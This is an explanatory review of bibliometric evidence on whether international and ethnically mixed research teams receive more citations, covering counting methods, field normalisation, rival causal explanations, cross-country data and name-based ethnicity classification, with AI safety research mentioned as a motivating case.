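# International and ethnically mixed coauthorship and its measured effect on research impact

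## What is measured, and what could explain a citation gap

An internationally coauthored paper has authors working in at least two countries. *International Research Collaboration* (Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee, 2018) reports that the international share of articles in Web of Science, a large database of journals, rose from 10% in 1990 to 25% in 2011. On average, international papers collect more citations than papers from a single country, and papers whose authors' names suggest several ethnic backgrounds collect more than papers whose authors' names suggest only one. These gaps could mean that mixed teams do better research, or only that their research attracts more citations.

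The question matters in practice for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because much of that work is done in a few cities. METR, which tests whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help, is based in Berkeley, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, is headquartered in London, according to the think tank CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. The case for spreading the field over more places is much stronger if mixed teams produce better research than if they only reach more readers.

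### Addresses, names and citations

Researchers infer collaboration from the published papers. A journal article lists each author's institution and its address, which databases such as Web of Science and Scopus store, and a paper counts as international when its addresses include at least two countries. Wagner and colleagues use this rule but acknowledge that nobody can tell from the addresses how closely the coauthors worked together. In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, Waltman and van Eck (2015) count the distinct country names on each paper. Because Web of Science lists England and Scotland separately, a paper by one author in Leeds and another in Glasgow counts as international, as does a paper by a single author who holds posts in two countries.

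The addresses listed on a paper do not show ethnic background, so researchers infer it from names with a classifier, a program that assigns each name to the group it most probably comes from. The result is a guess about ancestry, and a surname gives little idea of where a person grew up, studied or learned to do research. This makes it hard to use such data to argue that mixed teams succeed because their members know different things.

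A citation is an entry in the reference list of a later paper. Databases match these entries to the cited papers and count them, usually over a fixed period. Waltman and van Eck use four calendar years, starting with the year of publication. The total is a rather weak measure of quality. In *Which international co-authorships produce higher quality journal articles?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) point out that citations mostly reflect a paper's significance to other academics, whereas experts who judge quality also look for rigour, originality and value to society.

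Raw citation totals are also hard to compare across fields, because citation habits differ. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks research output by subject and country. In its *Still a drop in the bucket*, the average AI safety article has 28 citations and the average AI article has 16, so a paper with 20 citations is above average as AI research but below average as AI safety research. Totals also depend on an article's age. The tables in ETO's *AI safety*, which cover articles from 2019 to 2024, show 48.1 citations per article for the United States and 13 for India. But India's output grew by 1,481% over those years and America's by 66%, so the Indian articles are on average much newer and have had less time to collect citations. Some of the difference must therefore come from age, though the tables don't show how much.

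The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\bar{c}_{\text{field, year}}}$$

A score of 1 is the world average, and a score of 2 means twice as many citations as the average paper of the same field and age. Some versions also adjust for document type, including the one that *Using citation-based indicators to compare bilateral research collaborations* (Pohl, 2024) takes from the commercial analysis tool SciVal. This adjustment is justified because review articles collect between 1.3 and 6.7 times as many citations as ordinary research articles, depending on the subject, according to a large study that *Factors associating with or predicting more cited or higher quality journal articles* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2024) summarises.

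A few very highly cited papers can also skew average citation counts. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Why are co-authored academic articles more cited*, reduce this effect by replacing each count $c$ with $\ln(1+c)$ before they normalise. A paper with 1,000 citations then weighs about three times as much as a paper with 10, instead of a hundred times as much. To address the same problem, Waltman and van Eck supplement the plain average with the share of a country's papers that fall in the top 10% of their field and year by citations.

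Normalisation is only as good as the field definitions it uses. Kousha and Thelwall note that articles in a fast-growing topic tend to beat their field's average, because many new papers cite a small stock of older ones. AI safety looks like such a topic. On ETO's figures, an ordinary AI safety paper measured against AI as a whole would score about 1.75 before any adjustment for year. If international teams concentrate on such topics, their normalised scores will overstate their impact.

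### Whole and fractional counting

Suppose a paper has authors in four countries. Whole counting, also called full counting, gives each country credit for a complete paper. Fractional counting gives each country a quarter, or some other share, so that the shares add up to one.

Waltman and van Eck show why the choice of counting method matters with a world of four papers and two countries. Country A alone writes two papers, with 3 and 6 citations. Country B alone writes one, with 1 citation. Together they write a fourth, with 10. The average is 5 citations, so the normalised scores are 0.6, 1.2, 0.2 and 2.0. With whole counting, country A averages (0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.27 and country B averages (0.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.10. Both countries are above the world average of 1, even though they wrote all the papers between them. With fractional counting, the joint paper has a weight of one half in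 each country, and the averages are 1.12 for A and 0.80 for B.

The excess arises because whole counting enters the most successful paper twice. For $n$ papers, where paper $i$ has a citation score $c_i$ and authors in $m_i$ countries, Waltman and van Eck define the bonus as

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\sum m_i c_i}{\sum m_i} - \frac{\sum c_i}{n}$$

which is 1.20 − 1 = 0.20 in the example. It is positive whenever papers from more countries collect more citations. It also differs between fields, so a country that specialises in fields with a lot of international work looks better than it is.

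Fractional counting also requires an arbitrary choice of what to divide by. Waltman and van Eck give the example of a paper with five authors and three countries, one of which appears only as an author's second affiliation. That country gets a third of the credit if it is divided equally among countries, but a tenth if it is divided equally among authors and that author's share is split between the two affiliations. They prefer to divide by authors or by addresses. The choice of indicator may not matter much for large countries. *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) reports strong correlations between the various measures for these countries, though the correlations weaken as smaller countries are included.

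Whole counting can mislead when a partner is small, as in Pohl's case of Sweden and Bulgaria. Their joint papers had a very high citation score, but 242 of the 653 had more than 100 authors, and papers of that size usually involve many countries. The score therefore had rather little to do with Swedes and Bulgarians working together. Pohl recommends fractional counting or, where that takes too much labour, leaving out every paper with more than ten authors. ETO's tables also use whole counting. They give the United States 21% of AI safety articles and China 12%, and an article with authors in both countries counts towards both figures.

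Double counting affects only country averages, because a direct comparison of international and domestic papers counts each paper once. In the four-paper example, the joint paper scores 2.0 and the three domestic papers average 0.67, however the credit is divided. Fractional counting corrects the country rankings, but it doesn't explain why the joint paper had 10 citations.

### Country, ethnicity and location

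Discussions of "diverse" research often conflate three things that can vary independently: the country where an author works, the author's ethnic background, and the places where a field's researchers live.

Coauthorship can be ethnically mixed without being international, as in a paper by four people at one laboratory in Berkeley with Chinese, Indian, Russian and English surnames. It can also be international but ethnically uniform, as in a paper by a Smith in London and a Jones in San Francisco. Richard Freeman and Wei Huang of Harvard studied the ethnic mix of more than 1.5 million authors using only papers published in the United States, as Vence describes in *Diversity Strengthens Publications*. *Multidimensional diversity and research impact in political science* enters ethnic and regional diversity as separate variables, so that each can have its own association with citations. Even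 careful sources sometimes mix up location and nationality. ETO assigns articles to countries by the location of the author's organisation, so an Indian citizen employed in Berkeley counts as the United States, yet its note on missing data refers to "author nationality".

Location is a property of a whole field, not of any one paper. A field with one research group in each of twenty countries is widely spread but has no international papers if the groups never write together, while a field confined to two cities on different continents could have only international papers. A funder who opens a research centre in Nairobi changes where the field's researchers live, but whether any international coauthorship follows depends on whom the new researchers write with. So evidence that international papers do well is at best indirect evidence for spreading a field out.

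For AI safety, the degree of concentration also depends on whom one counts. An older tally in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, which covers organisations set up to do this work, found that 61 of the 112 safety and policy jobs on one job board were in San Francisco and 16 were in London. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts safety papers by anyone, and found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150 of 954 such papers from two large machine-learning conferences in 2026. The search probably missed some links, but far too few to change the conclusion that most people who publish on safety at these conferences work outside the organisations that the job board covers.

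### Four explanations

Statistical associations between teams and citations are easy to find but hard to interpret. Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz (2025), in *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts*, analysed 43,190 papers in economics and business and found that collaboration and funding were both associated with more citations and a smaller chance of having none. At least four mechanisms would produce that result. Kousha and Thelwall reviewed the many studies that relate features of an article to its citations and concluded that none has proved cause and effect. To distinguish between the mechanisms, we need to ask what else we would observe if each were operating.

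The most attractive explanation is that mixed teams have more varied knowledge. People who trained in different places know different methods and literatures, and a team that combines them may have ideas that no member would have had alone. In the social sciences, a foreign coauthor may also know another society well, which a comparative study needs. If varied knowledge is the main cause, experts should rate mixed papers higher, above all for originality. Mixed papers should also have higher novelty scores, which measure how unusual the combinations of sources in a reference list are. Since good ideas are useful everywhere, some of the extra citations should come from countries where none of the authors works or, for an ethnically mixed team within one country, from researchers outside the authors' ethnic groups. An author who writes with both mixed and uniform teams should also do better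 in the mixed ones.

Distance and difference also make collaboration harder, which may cancel the gain. Wagner and colleagues list time zones, travel, management clashes and the use of English as a second language. They also stress that tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working side by side, is hard to put into an email. They cite a meta-analysis of 108 multicultural teams by Stahl and colleagues (2010), which found that such teams were more creative but had more conflict over tasks and less social cohesion. A null result on novelty would therefore show only that these difficulties offset whatever varied knowledge adds, not that such knowledge is useless.

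Mixed teams may also be cited more because they have more people, money or data. Doctors in several countries can pool patients with a rare disease and reach a conclusion that no national study could support. European Union grants often require partners in at least three countries, and particle physicists go to CERN in Switzerland to use its equipment. On this account experts should again rate the papers higher, though for rigour and significance more than for originality, and third countries should again cite them more. There is no particular reason for novelty scores to rise. An author's international papers should be cited more than the same author's small domestic papers, but no more than domestic papers with as many authors and as much money. A larger national grant would then do just as well as a foreign partner, which would not be the case if the gap came from varied knowledge.

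Expert ratings do not cleanly separate a study's size from its merit. In the UK's national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels score research outputs. Thelwall and colleagues observe in their study of international papers that the instructions for panels in medicine and the life sciences let them consider "the scale, challenge and logistical difficulty posed by the research". A large multinational trial can therefore earn credit partly for its size.

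The gap could come from selection, meaning that researchers who coauthor internationally were already stronger before they collaborated. Stronger researchers receive more invitations from abroad, win more of the grants that require foreign partners and have more choice of colleagues. Their international papers would then also earn high ratings and citations from third countries, but would be no more novel than is usual for researchers of that standard. If selection explains the whole gap, the same researchers' domestic papers should do just as well.

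Even that comparison can be biased, because a researcher may save the most promising projects for foreign partners. The international papers would then come out ahead even if the partners added nothing. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that researchers seek out partners more eminent than themselves, and that the eminent name then attracts citations whether or not the paper is especially good. Names can influence experts too, and the REF panels see them on the published articles they read.

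The audience effect could produce a citation gap even if the papers did not differ in quality. Every author has colleagues, former students and conference acquaintances who know the work and may cite it, and authors in two countries have two such circles. Wagner and colleagues cite a finding by Börner and colleagues (2006) that citations tend to appear close to the authors first and spread outwards later, so citations to a paper with several addresses would start from several places. Self-citation works similarly, since a paper with ten authors has ten people who may cite it in their own later work. Bornmann (2016), in *Is collaboration among scientists related to the citation impact of papers*, suggests that self-citation is an important part of the advantage in biomedicine, but *Academic collaboration rates and citation associations vary substantially between countries and fields* (2019)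 treats it as only a partial explanation.

If the audience effect explains the whole citation gap, experts should rate international and domestic papers equally, and novelty scores should not differ. The extra citations should come from the authors themselves and the countries where they work, with little or nothing extra from third countries. An author's international papers would still collect more citations than the same author's domestic ones, because the partner's readers are added to the author's own. Wagner and colleagues object that an audience effect should fade as a paper becomes generally known, yet international papers keep their lead for many years. Partly for this reason, they turned to reputation as an explanation. The lead could also last because early citations bring later ones, since researchers often find papers through the reference lists of other papers.

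| Explanation | Expert ratings | Novelty scores | Citations from third countries | The same author's uniform or domestic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied knowledge | Higher | Higher | More | Do worse |
| More hands, money or data | Higher | No clear change | More | Do worse, unless equally large and well funded |
| Selection of stronger authors | Higher | No clear change | More | Do equally well |
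| Audience effect | No change | No change | Little or no increase | Have fewer citations, for want of the partner's readers |

No single column is enough to identify the explanation. High expert ratings would count against a pure audience effect, but they fit varied knowledge, extra resources and selection equally well. Only the comparison with an author's other papers can separate selection from all the other explanations. Varied knowledge, unlike a bigger budget, should raise novelty scores and keep international papers ahead of the same author's domestic papers when team size and funding are equal. The explanations can also operate together. *The link between ethnic diversity and scientific impact* (2021) models ethnic diversity as raising a paper's impact partly through novelty and partly through a more diverse audience. Thelwall and colleagues, in their study of author numbers, draw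 a more complicated diagram: extra authors bring expertise and resources, but also caution, trouble with coordination and a weaker weakest member, while a large grant can produce both a big team and good research. Because so many causes can act together, a test will seldom rule one out, and can usually only limit how much of the gap that cause could explain.

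## Citation comparisons of international and domestic papers

In an influential early comparison covering 28 fields for the European Commission, Narin, Stevens and Whitlow (1991) found that papers with authors in more than one member country received about twice as many citations as papers from a single institution. Papers with partners outside the Community were cited no more than these, so the advantage did not depend on having an American coauthor.

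Papers from a single institution are a rather weak baseline for international papers, because the comparison mixes the effect of a foreign partner with the effect of any outside partner. Whether the partner is foreign does seem to matter, however. Lancho Barrantes, Guerrero Bote and colleagues (2011), in *Citation Flows in the Zones of Influence of Scientific Collaborations*, cite several studies, including this one, in which international papers received far more citations than papers by different institutions in one country.

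Clarivate's *Ensure sustainable growth with a clear understanding of your research strengths* (2025), a guide from the company that runs Web of Science, puts the average advantage of international papers at 70%. This figure and the earlier 100% cover different countries and fields, so the difference between them needn't mean that the gap has shrunk. Clarivate now also offers an indicator that compares each paper only with papers of the same collaboration type, such as those with authors in exactly two countries, because a high score may otherwise come from collaboration patterns instead of research quality.

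International papers do not always have a citation advantage over domestic ones. Glänzel (2001) examined the 50 most active countries in 1995 and 1996 and found an advantage on average, but one or both countries gained nothing in some partnerships, as Pohl also notes. Pohl also describes a study of chemistry in 35 countries by Glänzel and Schubert (2001), in which domestic papers had higher citation rates than international ones in Canada, Morocco, Switzerland and Taiwan. The rates were about equal in the United Kingdom and the United States. Strong domestic research could explain the Swiss result, but it probably doesn't explain the Moroccan one.

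### More countries and longer distances

International papers could collect more citations because better journals accept them or because they outperform other papers in the same journal. Smith, Weinberger and colleagues (2014) measured both in *The Scientific Impact of Nations*, using 1.25 million articles that specialist journals in eight fields published between 1996 and 2012, with citations up to May 2013. They measured journal placement by sorting the journals into five tiers by impact factor, which is the average citation rate of a journal's recent articles. They measured citation performance by ranking each article against others from the same journal and year. They also tallied every combination of countries separately, which avoids choosing between whole and fractional counting.

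Articles with authors in more countries tended to do better on both measures. More than 25% of ecology articles from five or more countries ranked in the top tenth for their journal and year, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the number of countries made no difference. The benefit was smaller in condensed-matter physics. Smith and colleagues describe a strong effect in "most disciplines", and a press release, *International collaborations produce more influential science, analysis finds* (2014), quotes Smith making the broader claim that international papers did better in all eight fields. The effect remained positive when the models included the number of authors.

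The comparison within journals probably understates the total advantage. An international article that gets into a better journal is ranked against stronger articles, so the ranking leaves out any advantage it gained from the journal. The remaining advantage is not necessarily due to quality, since the audience effect would also produce it. Smith and colleagues suggest that generality may also contribute. A study that compares forests in the American southeast with forests in northern Spain addresses a broader question than one of the southeast alone, and ecologists who work elsewhere have more reason to cite it.

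Borders are a crude measure of how far apart coauthors are. Naik, Sugimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Geographic Diversity on Citation of Collaborative Research*, measured the distance between coauthors' cities by air travel, using 352,057 papers from 2005 and a map of that year's flights. Each flight on the route between two cities has the length

$$\ell = \frac{\text{kilometres}}{10{,}000} + 0.9999$$

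A direct flight of 6,000 km therefore counts as 1.6, and a journey of two 1,000 km flights counts as 2.2. Any journey with a change of plane counts as longer than any direct flight, which is reasonable if what matters is how hard it is for coauthors to meet.

Field-normalised citation scores rose by 0.25 for each unit of average distance, up to a distance of 1.60, and then fell by 0.08 per unit. On the fitted line, a paper at the peak scores 0.4 higher than a paper whose authors all work in the same place. Naik and colleagues then removed the part of the scores that university rankings could predict. The rise barely changed, at 0.24 per unit, but the decline halved to 0.04, so the decline comes partly from the universities involved. Few papers are at the longest distances, and their average scores vary widely.

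The overall peak is at about the width of the Atlantic, and it may have more to do with where the leading universities are than with distance itself, although the adjustment for rankings hardly moved it. The peak varies by city, from 1.40 for London to 2.96 for Beijing. Naik and colleagues point out that the major European and American research centres lie between about 1.2 and 1.9 from London, while the large American centres are between 2 and 3 from Beijing. Boston shows no initial rise because some of its most successful partners are in neighbouring Cambridge, Massachusetts.

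In the same data, papers on what Naik and colleagues call "well-trodden" routes had lower citation scores than papers by authors a similar distance apart on less popular routes. The busiest links between two countries were Canada–United States, with 3,447 collaborations, and Germany–United States, with 3,043. People who have worked together for years may have less left to learn from each other. But selection would produce the same pattern if researchers took on routine projects with partners they already knew and went to the trouble of an unusual partnership only for a promising idea. The evidence for these dips is also weaker than the evidence for the peak, because Naik and colleagues identified the dips from plotted averages and their two-part line is too simple to test them.

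Their other main measure is the entropy of the distances between coauthors, which is higher when the distances on a paper are more varied. Citation scores rose by 0.69 per unit of entropy, or 0.66 after the adjustment for rankings. The slope was lower in each of the twelve fields they analysed separately, from 0.15 in mathematics to 0.56 in clinical medicine, so some of the overall slope must come from differences between fields. Larger teams can also have more varied distances, and the models don't adjust for the number of authors.

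Studies disagree about which fields benefit most. Lancho Barrantes and colleagues cite earlier work in which collaboration of any kind helped more in physics and astronomy than in the social sciences. But Naik and colleagues found that citations rose more steeply with both distance and entropy in the social sciences than in physics. Lancho-Barrantes, Guerrero-Bote and de Moya-Anegon (2013), in *Citation increments between collaborating countries*, also found the largest effects in the social sciences, followed by engineering. Mathematics is low on both of Naik's measures, and its citations were not significantly related to distance, perhaps because mathematicians need little shared equipment or data. Their small teams also leave less room for the entropy measure to vary.

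### Differences between countries

*Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* (Toney and Flagg, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares the ten largest producers of research, counting the European Union as one country. It uses 41.8 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and defines a highly cited paper as one in the top 10% of its field and year. In all ten, international papers were more likely than domestic ones to be highly cited. India had the lowest shares, at 27% of its international papers and 11% of its domestic ones. The highly cited share also rose in all ten with the number of countries on a paper, most steeply in Brazil, where it was 30 percentage points higher for papers from four or more countries than for papers from two.

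Many countries have well over 10% of their papers in the top 10%, probably because the ranking includes many rarely cited papers that Toney and Flagg left out of the comparison for lack of information about the authors' countries.

CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* extends the data to 2022 and reports the largest gap for China, where 33% of international papers and 10% of domestic papers were highly cited. An appendix to the original brief covers individual EU countries. It gives the highly cited share of each country's papers overall and of its international papers, from which the domestic share can be calculated. In Romania, for example, a third of the papers were international, and 27% of those were highly cited, compared with 13% of all Romanian papers. This implies that about 6% of domestic papers were highly cited.

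| Country | International papers that are highly cited | Domestic papers that are highly cited | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 44% | 32% (calculated) | 12 |
| Germany | 37% | 23% (calculated) | 14 |
| India | 27% | 11% | 16 |
| Poland | 29% | 10% (calculated) | 19 |
| Romania | 27% | 6% (calculated) | 21 |
| China (to 2022) | 33% | 10% | 23 |

The domestic shares in these six countries range from 6% to 32%, while the international shares range only from 27% to 44%. Poland and Romania have wide gaps mainly because their domestic papers attract few citations, not because their international papers do unusually well. Pohl's comparison of papers with equal numbers of authors also found the largest advantage for China and the smallest for the United States.

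### Which partner gains

A joint paper belongs to both countries and is compared with each country's domestic papers. Suppose one country's domestic papers average 0.6 in field-normalised citations and the other's average 1.4. If their joint papers average 1.0, halfway between the two, that is 0.4 above the first country's domestic average and 0.4 below the second's. The lower-cited country then has a citation advantage from collaboration, even though the joint papers are cited no more than the two domestic averages would predict.

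Smith and colleagues found that ecology articles by American and Chinese coauthors appeared in higher-ranked journals than articles by Chinese authors alone, but in lower-ranked journals than articles by American authors alone. Articles by French and American coauthors appeared in higher-ranked journals than articles from either country alone. Within a given journal, Brazil and the United States both gained citations from writing together, only one partner gained when Switzerland and the United States collaborated, and neither gained when Canada and the United Kingdom did.

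KISTI's *Effective International Research Collaboration* (2026), a summary of a report by a South Korean research institute, applies a stricter test to papers by American and Chinese coauthors, counting results as synergy only if they exceed the two countries' combined capabilities. Across subfields, the share of results that passed was 61.3% in 2008, 91.3% in 2018 and 85.8% in 2023. KISTI attributes the rise to the countries' shrinking difference in capability, but acknowledges that this can't explain the later fall. Partners of similar strength achieved synergy fairly easily, but outstanding results required both to be exceptionally strong.

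Studies disagree on whether countries with lower citation impact gain more from international collaboration. Lancho-Barrantes, Guerrero-Bote and de Moya-Anegon found that gains tended to be smaller for countries with higher citation impact. In *Quantifying the benefits of international scientific collaboration*, Guerrero Bote, Olmeda-Gómez and de Moya-Anegón (2013) expected a country's impact to influence how much it gained, but found no significant effect. Two of the three researchers worked on both papers, so the disagreement probably comes from the method. The CSET figures suggest that weaker countries gain more, but six countries are too few for a fair test. The advantage may also depend on how impact is measured. Thelwall and colleagues found that UK experts gave higher scores to work with partners from countries that spend heavily on research, even if those countries' citation averages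 were below the UK's.

Some apparent gains come from papers by very large consortia, as with Sweden and Bulgaria. In Pohl's data for 2016, joint Indonesian-Israeli papers scored 82, but those with up to ten authors scored only 1.4.

A country's citation gain also depends on whether it leads the paper. In *Follow the leader*, Chinchilla-Rodríguez, Sugimoto and Larivière (2019) analysed 19.5 million papers from 2000 to 2016 and compared the 94 countries with at least 7,000 papers each. They treated the country of the corresponding author, who is often the senior author, as the leader. For each country, they compared the average field-normalised citations of the international papers it led with the average for those it joined but did not lead. Every country except the United States averaged more citations on the papers that another country led.

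Their discussion section adds Switzerland, Sweden, Finland, Singapore and Australia to the countries that have higher impact when they lead. The two statements probably differ because papers led by these countries exceed the world average but not the countries' own average when another country leads. For countries that spend less than 1% of GDP on research and development, only international papers exceeded the world average. For those that spend least, even international papers mostly did so only when another country led.

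*Follow the leader* doesn't state the difference for each country in its text, but a smaller study, *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, shows how large it can be. That study compares 3,176 American and 616 British stem cell papers by average citations.

| Country | Domestic papers | International papers that it led | International papers that it did not lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 10.1 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
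| United States | 15.0 | 20.3 | 15.3 |

British researchers gained the most citations when they joined international papers led by other countries, while American researchers gained the most when they led international papers themselves. When Americans joined papers that others led, the difference in citations from their domestic papers was not statistically significant.

The projects that researchers join may be larger or better funded than the ones they can organise themselves, so these figures don't show that a British team would get more citations by handing over the lead. The averages are also affected by how papers are counted. A paper with authors in thirty countries and one corresponding author counts as led by one country and not led by the other twenty-nine. Since papers from many countries collect the most citations, they raise the average for papers that a country doesn't lead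 much more often than the average for papers that it does. Chinchilla-Rodríguez and colleagues are more concerned that if evaluators reward citations, researchers in poorer countries have a reason to join foreign projects instead of setting their own research agenda.

### Open countries and international papers

*Open countries have strong science* (Wagner and Jonkers, 2017) compared countries instead of individual papers. It used nearly 2.5 million papers published in 2013, with three years of field-normalised citations and fractional counting by author. Its openness index was based on each country's share of international papers and the movement of researchers into and out of the country. Across 33 countries, openness and citation impact were closely correlated, with openness statistically accounting for about 70% of the variation in impact ($r^2$ = 0.7). Public spending on research correlated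 only weakly with impact. Hungary and Mexico were open but had low impact, while the United States, Italy, Spain and Finland had high impact despite low openness. A 2018 correction removed some double counting from the published graph but left every country in the same category.

Wagner and Jonkers acknowledge that correlation is not causation, though they still advise governments to move away from funding only national researchers. A more specific difficulty is that a country's average already includes its international papers. If a share $p$ of its papers are international, the average is

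$$\bar{s} = p\,s_{\text{int}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{dom}}$$

Suppose that international papers score 1.5 and domestic papers 1.0 in every country. A country with Switzerland's international share, 42%, averages 1.21, and a country with a share of 20% averages 1.10. More open countries would have higher impact even if the whole gap between international and domestic papers came from the audience effect. Fractional counting weakens this link but doesn't remove it. The correlation between countries' openness and impact is therefore not independent evidence for the benefits of collaboration, since the gap between papers would produce some of that correlation.

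The correlation could also arise even if international and domestic papers from the same country had equal impact. For example, 40% of papers might be international in a small, rich country where every paper scores 1.4, and 20% in a larger, poorer country where every paper scores 0.8. The more open country would have the higher impact, although international papers did no better than domestic ones in either country. Wealth could account for the difference in scores, and size for the difference in openness, because researchers in a small country have fewer potential partners at home. A correlation between countries therefore can't show whether foreign partners improve the work.

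More recent data show a looser relationship. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2026* (2025) compares the 32 countries with at least 20 ranked universities. The correlation between international coauthorship and research quality, which Times Higher Education measures with four citation metrics, is 0.5 ($r^2$ = 0.25). The samples and measures differ from those behind the earlier figure, so a direct comparison is unreliable. Times Higher Education describes the trend as "barely visible in some nations". Chile ranks fifth for international coauthorship but 24th for quality. China ranks seventh for quality but has the second-lowest share of international papers.

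China is the clearest example of patterns between countries differing from patterns within them. It contradicts the idea that countries need to be open to have high impact, yet it has the widest citation gap between international and domestic papers in CSET's data. Its trend over time doesn't fit the idea either. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), the international share of Chinese papers fell in all 20 subject categories between 2018 and 2022, and by 2022 China's citation impact was above the world average in all of them. The share fell because domestic output grew faster, so Chinese researchers had not necessarily cut back on foreign partners. In AI, CSET found that much of China's rise relative to the United States in highly cited papers came from work without foreign coauthors.

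International papers still lead in citations, however. Clarivate's *Global research collaboration is changing* reports that the average citation impact of Chinese papers has caught up with the American average, but that papers by authors from both countries still score higher. Caroline Wagner, who coauthored the openness study, told Times Higher Education that China does extremely well at the frontier of research but has a "very, very long tail" of weaker work by scholars without international connections. If she is right, much of the gap between China's international and domestic papers may arise because its best researchers are the ones who collaborate abroad.

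## Citation comparisons of ethnically mixed and uniform teams

Studies of ethnically mixed teams have the same selection problem as studies of international ones, because strong researchers have a wider choice of coauthors both at home and abroad. In three large studies that inferred ethnicity from names, mixed teams generally received more citations than uniform ones, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 48%. Most of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers compared and what they held constant.

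### Inferring ethnicity from names

The name classifiers in the three studies use different groups. AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon (2018), in *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration*, used a classifier with 13 groups. It separates British, French, Germanic, Italian and Nordic names but groups all East Asian names except Japanese ones together. Freeman and Huang (2015), in *Collaborating with People Like Me*, used a program by William Kerr with nine groups. It puts most continental Europeans together but separates Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese names. The program also uses the metropolitan area where a person lives, because some groups are concentrated in certain cities. *Multidimensional diversity and research impact in political science*, by Yuner Zhu and Edmund Cheng, uses eight groups, one of which covers all Asians.

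The choice of ethnic groups determines which teams count as mixed. With the 13 groups, a paper by a Dupont and a Rossi is mixed, and a paper by a Wang and a Kim is uniform. The nine groups reverse both results, and with Zhu and Cheng's groups both papers are uniform.

Surnames are a poor guide to ethnicity for some groups. Many African Americans have English surnames, so a program that uses only the surname tends to classify them as English, and Kerr's nine groups include none for people of African descent. Zhu and Cheng tried to reduce this error by combining the surname with the author's location, because a Williams in a place with many black residents is more likely to be black than a Williams elsewhere. They tested the program on 1,000 authors whom two people had classified by hand, and it was more than 90% accurate for every group. But it still put too many authors in the African and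 African American group, so they themselves checked the 300 most productive authors in that group.

AlShebli and colleagues report that their classifier was 80% accurate on 20 million distinct names. At that accuracy, if two authors belong to the same group and the errors are independent, the program classifies both correctly only 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases it gets exactly one of them wrong, so a uniform paper looks mixed. Random errors like these put some teams in the wrong category, which makes a real citation gap between mixed and uniform teams look smaller than it is. Systematic errors, such as the one for African Americans, could bias the gap in either direction.

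### Measuring how mixed a team is

Once every author has a group, AlShebli and colleagues measure the diversity of a paper as one minus the sum of the squared group shares:

$$d = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of authors in group $k$. For a paper with two British authors, one Indian and one Japanese, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.625. This is the probability that two random draws from the author list, with replacement, pick people from different groups. The index is 0 for a uniform team.

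The highest possible score on the index depends on the number of authors. With $n$ authors from $n$ different groups, the index is $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.5 for two authors, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Ranking papers by the index therefore partly ranks them by team size. Larger teams tend to be cited more whatever their ethnic mix, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of authors constant.

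### American teams and their authors' past records

Freeman and Huang separated ethnic from international collaboration by using only papers by authors based in the United States. Their article covers over 2.5 million papers from 1985 to 2008. They show in the revised working paper behind the article that the share of authors with English names fell from 57% to 46% over that period, while the share with Chinese names rose from 5% to 14%. In the first version, from February 2014, they estimated from authors' initials that 85% of the additional authors with Chinese names were born in China. Much of the growing ethnic mix in American science therefore came from immigration.

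Coauthors shared an ethnic group more often than chance would predict, a pattern called homophily. On two-author papers, 16.6% of first authors and 9.2% of second authors had Chinese names, so random pairing would produce two Chinese names on 1.5% of papers. The actual figure was 4.2%, or 2.7 times as many. Pairs of English names were only 1.1 times as common as chance would predict. The higher ratio for Chinese names doesn't show that Chinese researchers care more about working with their own group, because a group that makes up half of all authors can't exceed its expected share by nearly as large a factor. The data also aren't enough to determine which group's preferences produced the pattern.

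To relate homophily to citations, Freeman and Huang gave each paper a homophily index, which is higher when more of its authors share a group. The first version of their study gave extra weight to small groups, because two members of a small group are less likely to end up together by chance. If one group made up 80% of authors and another 20%, a pair from the larger group scored 0.36, a pair from the smaller group 0.96 and a mixed pair 0.33. The revised version uses a different index, which averages 0.70 for two-author papers, close to what the unweighted sum of squared group shares would give. That sum equals one minus the diversity index above.

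The main regressions cover about 1.5 million papers with two to four authors. Freeman and Huang ranked the papers by citations on a scale from 0 to 100 and controlled for the year, subfield, state, numbers of addresses and references, and each author's ethnic group. Without the control for ethnic group, the result could reflect lower citation rates for some groups. They then added how many papers the first and last authors had previously written and whether those papers had appeared in journals with above-median impact factors. They repeated the analysis with papers in PubMed, a biomedical database, because better software exists there to tell apart authors with the same name.

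The table shows how many percentile points a paper gained or lost for each one-unit rise in the homophily index.

| Authors on the paper | Web of Science | Web of Science, with past records | PubMed | PubMed, with past records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | +0.37 | +0.57 | −0.61 | −0.35 |
| Three | −0.46 | −0.30 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Four | −1.23 | −0.96 | −0.83 | −0.54 |

Only three of these twelve estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level: both Web of Science figures for four authors, and the PubMed figure for four authors without past records. Even the largest of them is small. If the index is the sum of squared shares, a four-author team split 2, 1, 1 scores 0.375 and a uniform one scores 1, so by that estimate the uniform team ranks about 0.8 points lower. Each extra reference in a paper was associated with a rise of 0.4 points, so the gap is about the same as that associated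 with two references. Papers whose last author had an above-median journal record ranked 4.9 points higher.

The association was stronger for most larger teams. It rose from 2.7 points per unit with five authors to 6.6 with eight and 9.4 with ten, though the figure for nine authors was not significant. These estimates are not adjusted for past records, so they are hard to compare with those that are.

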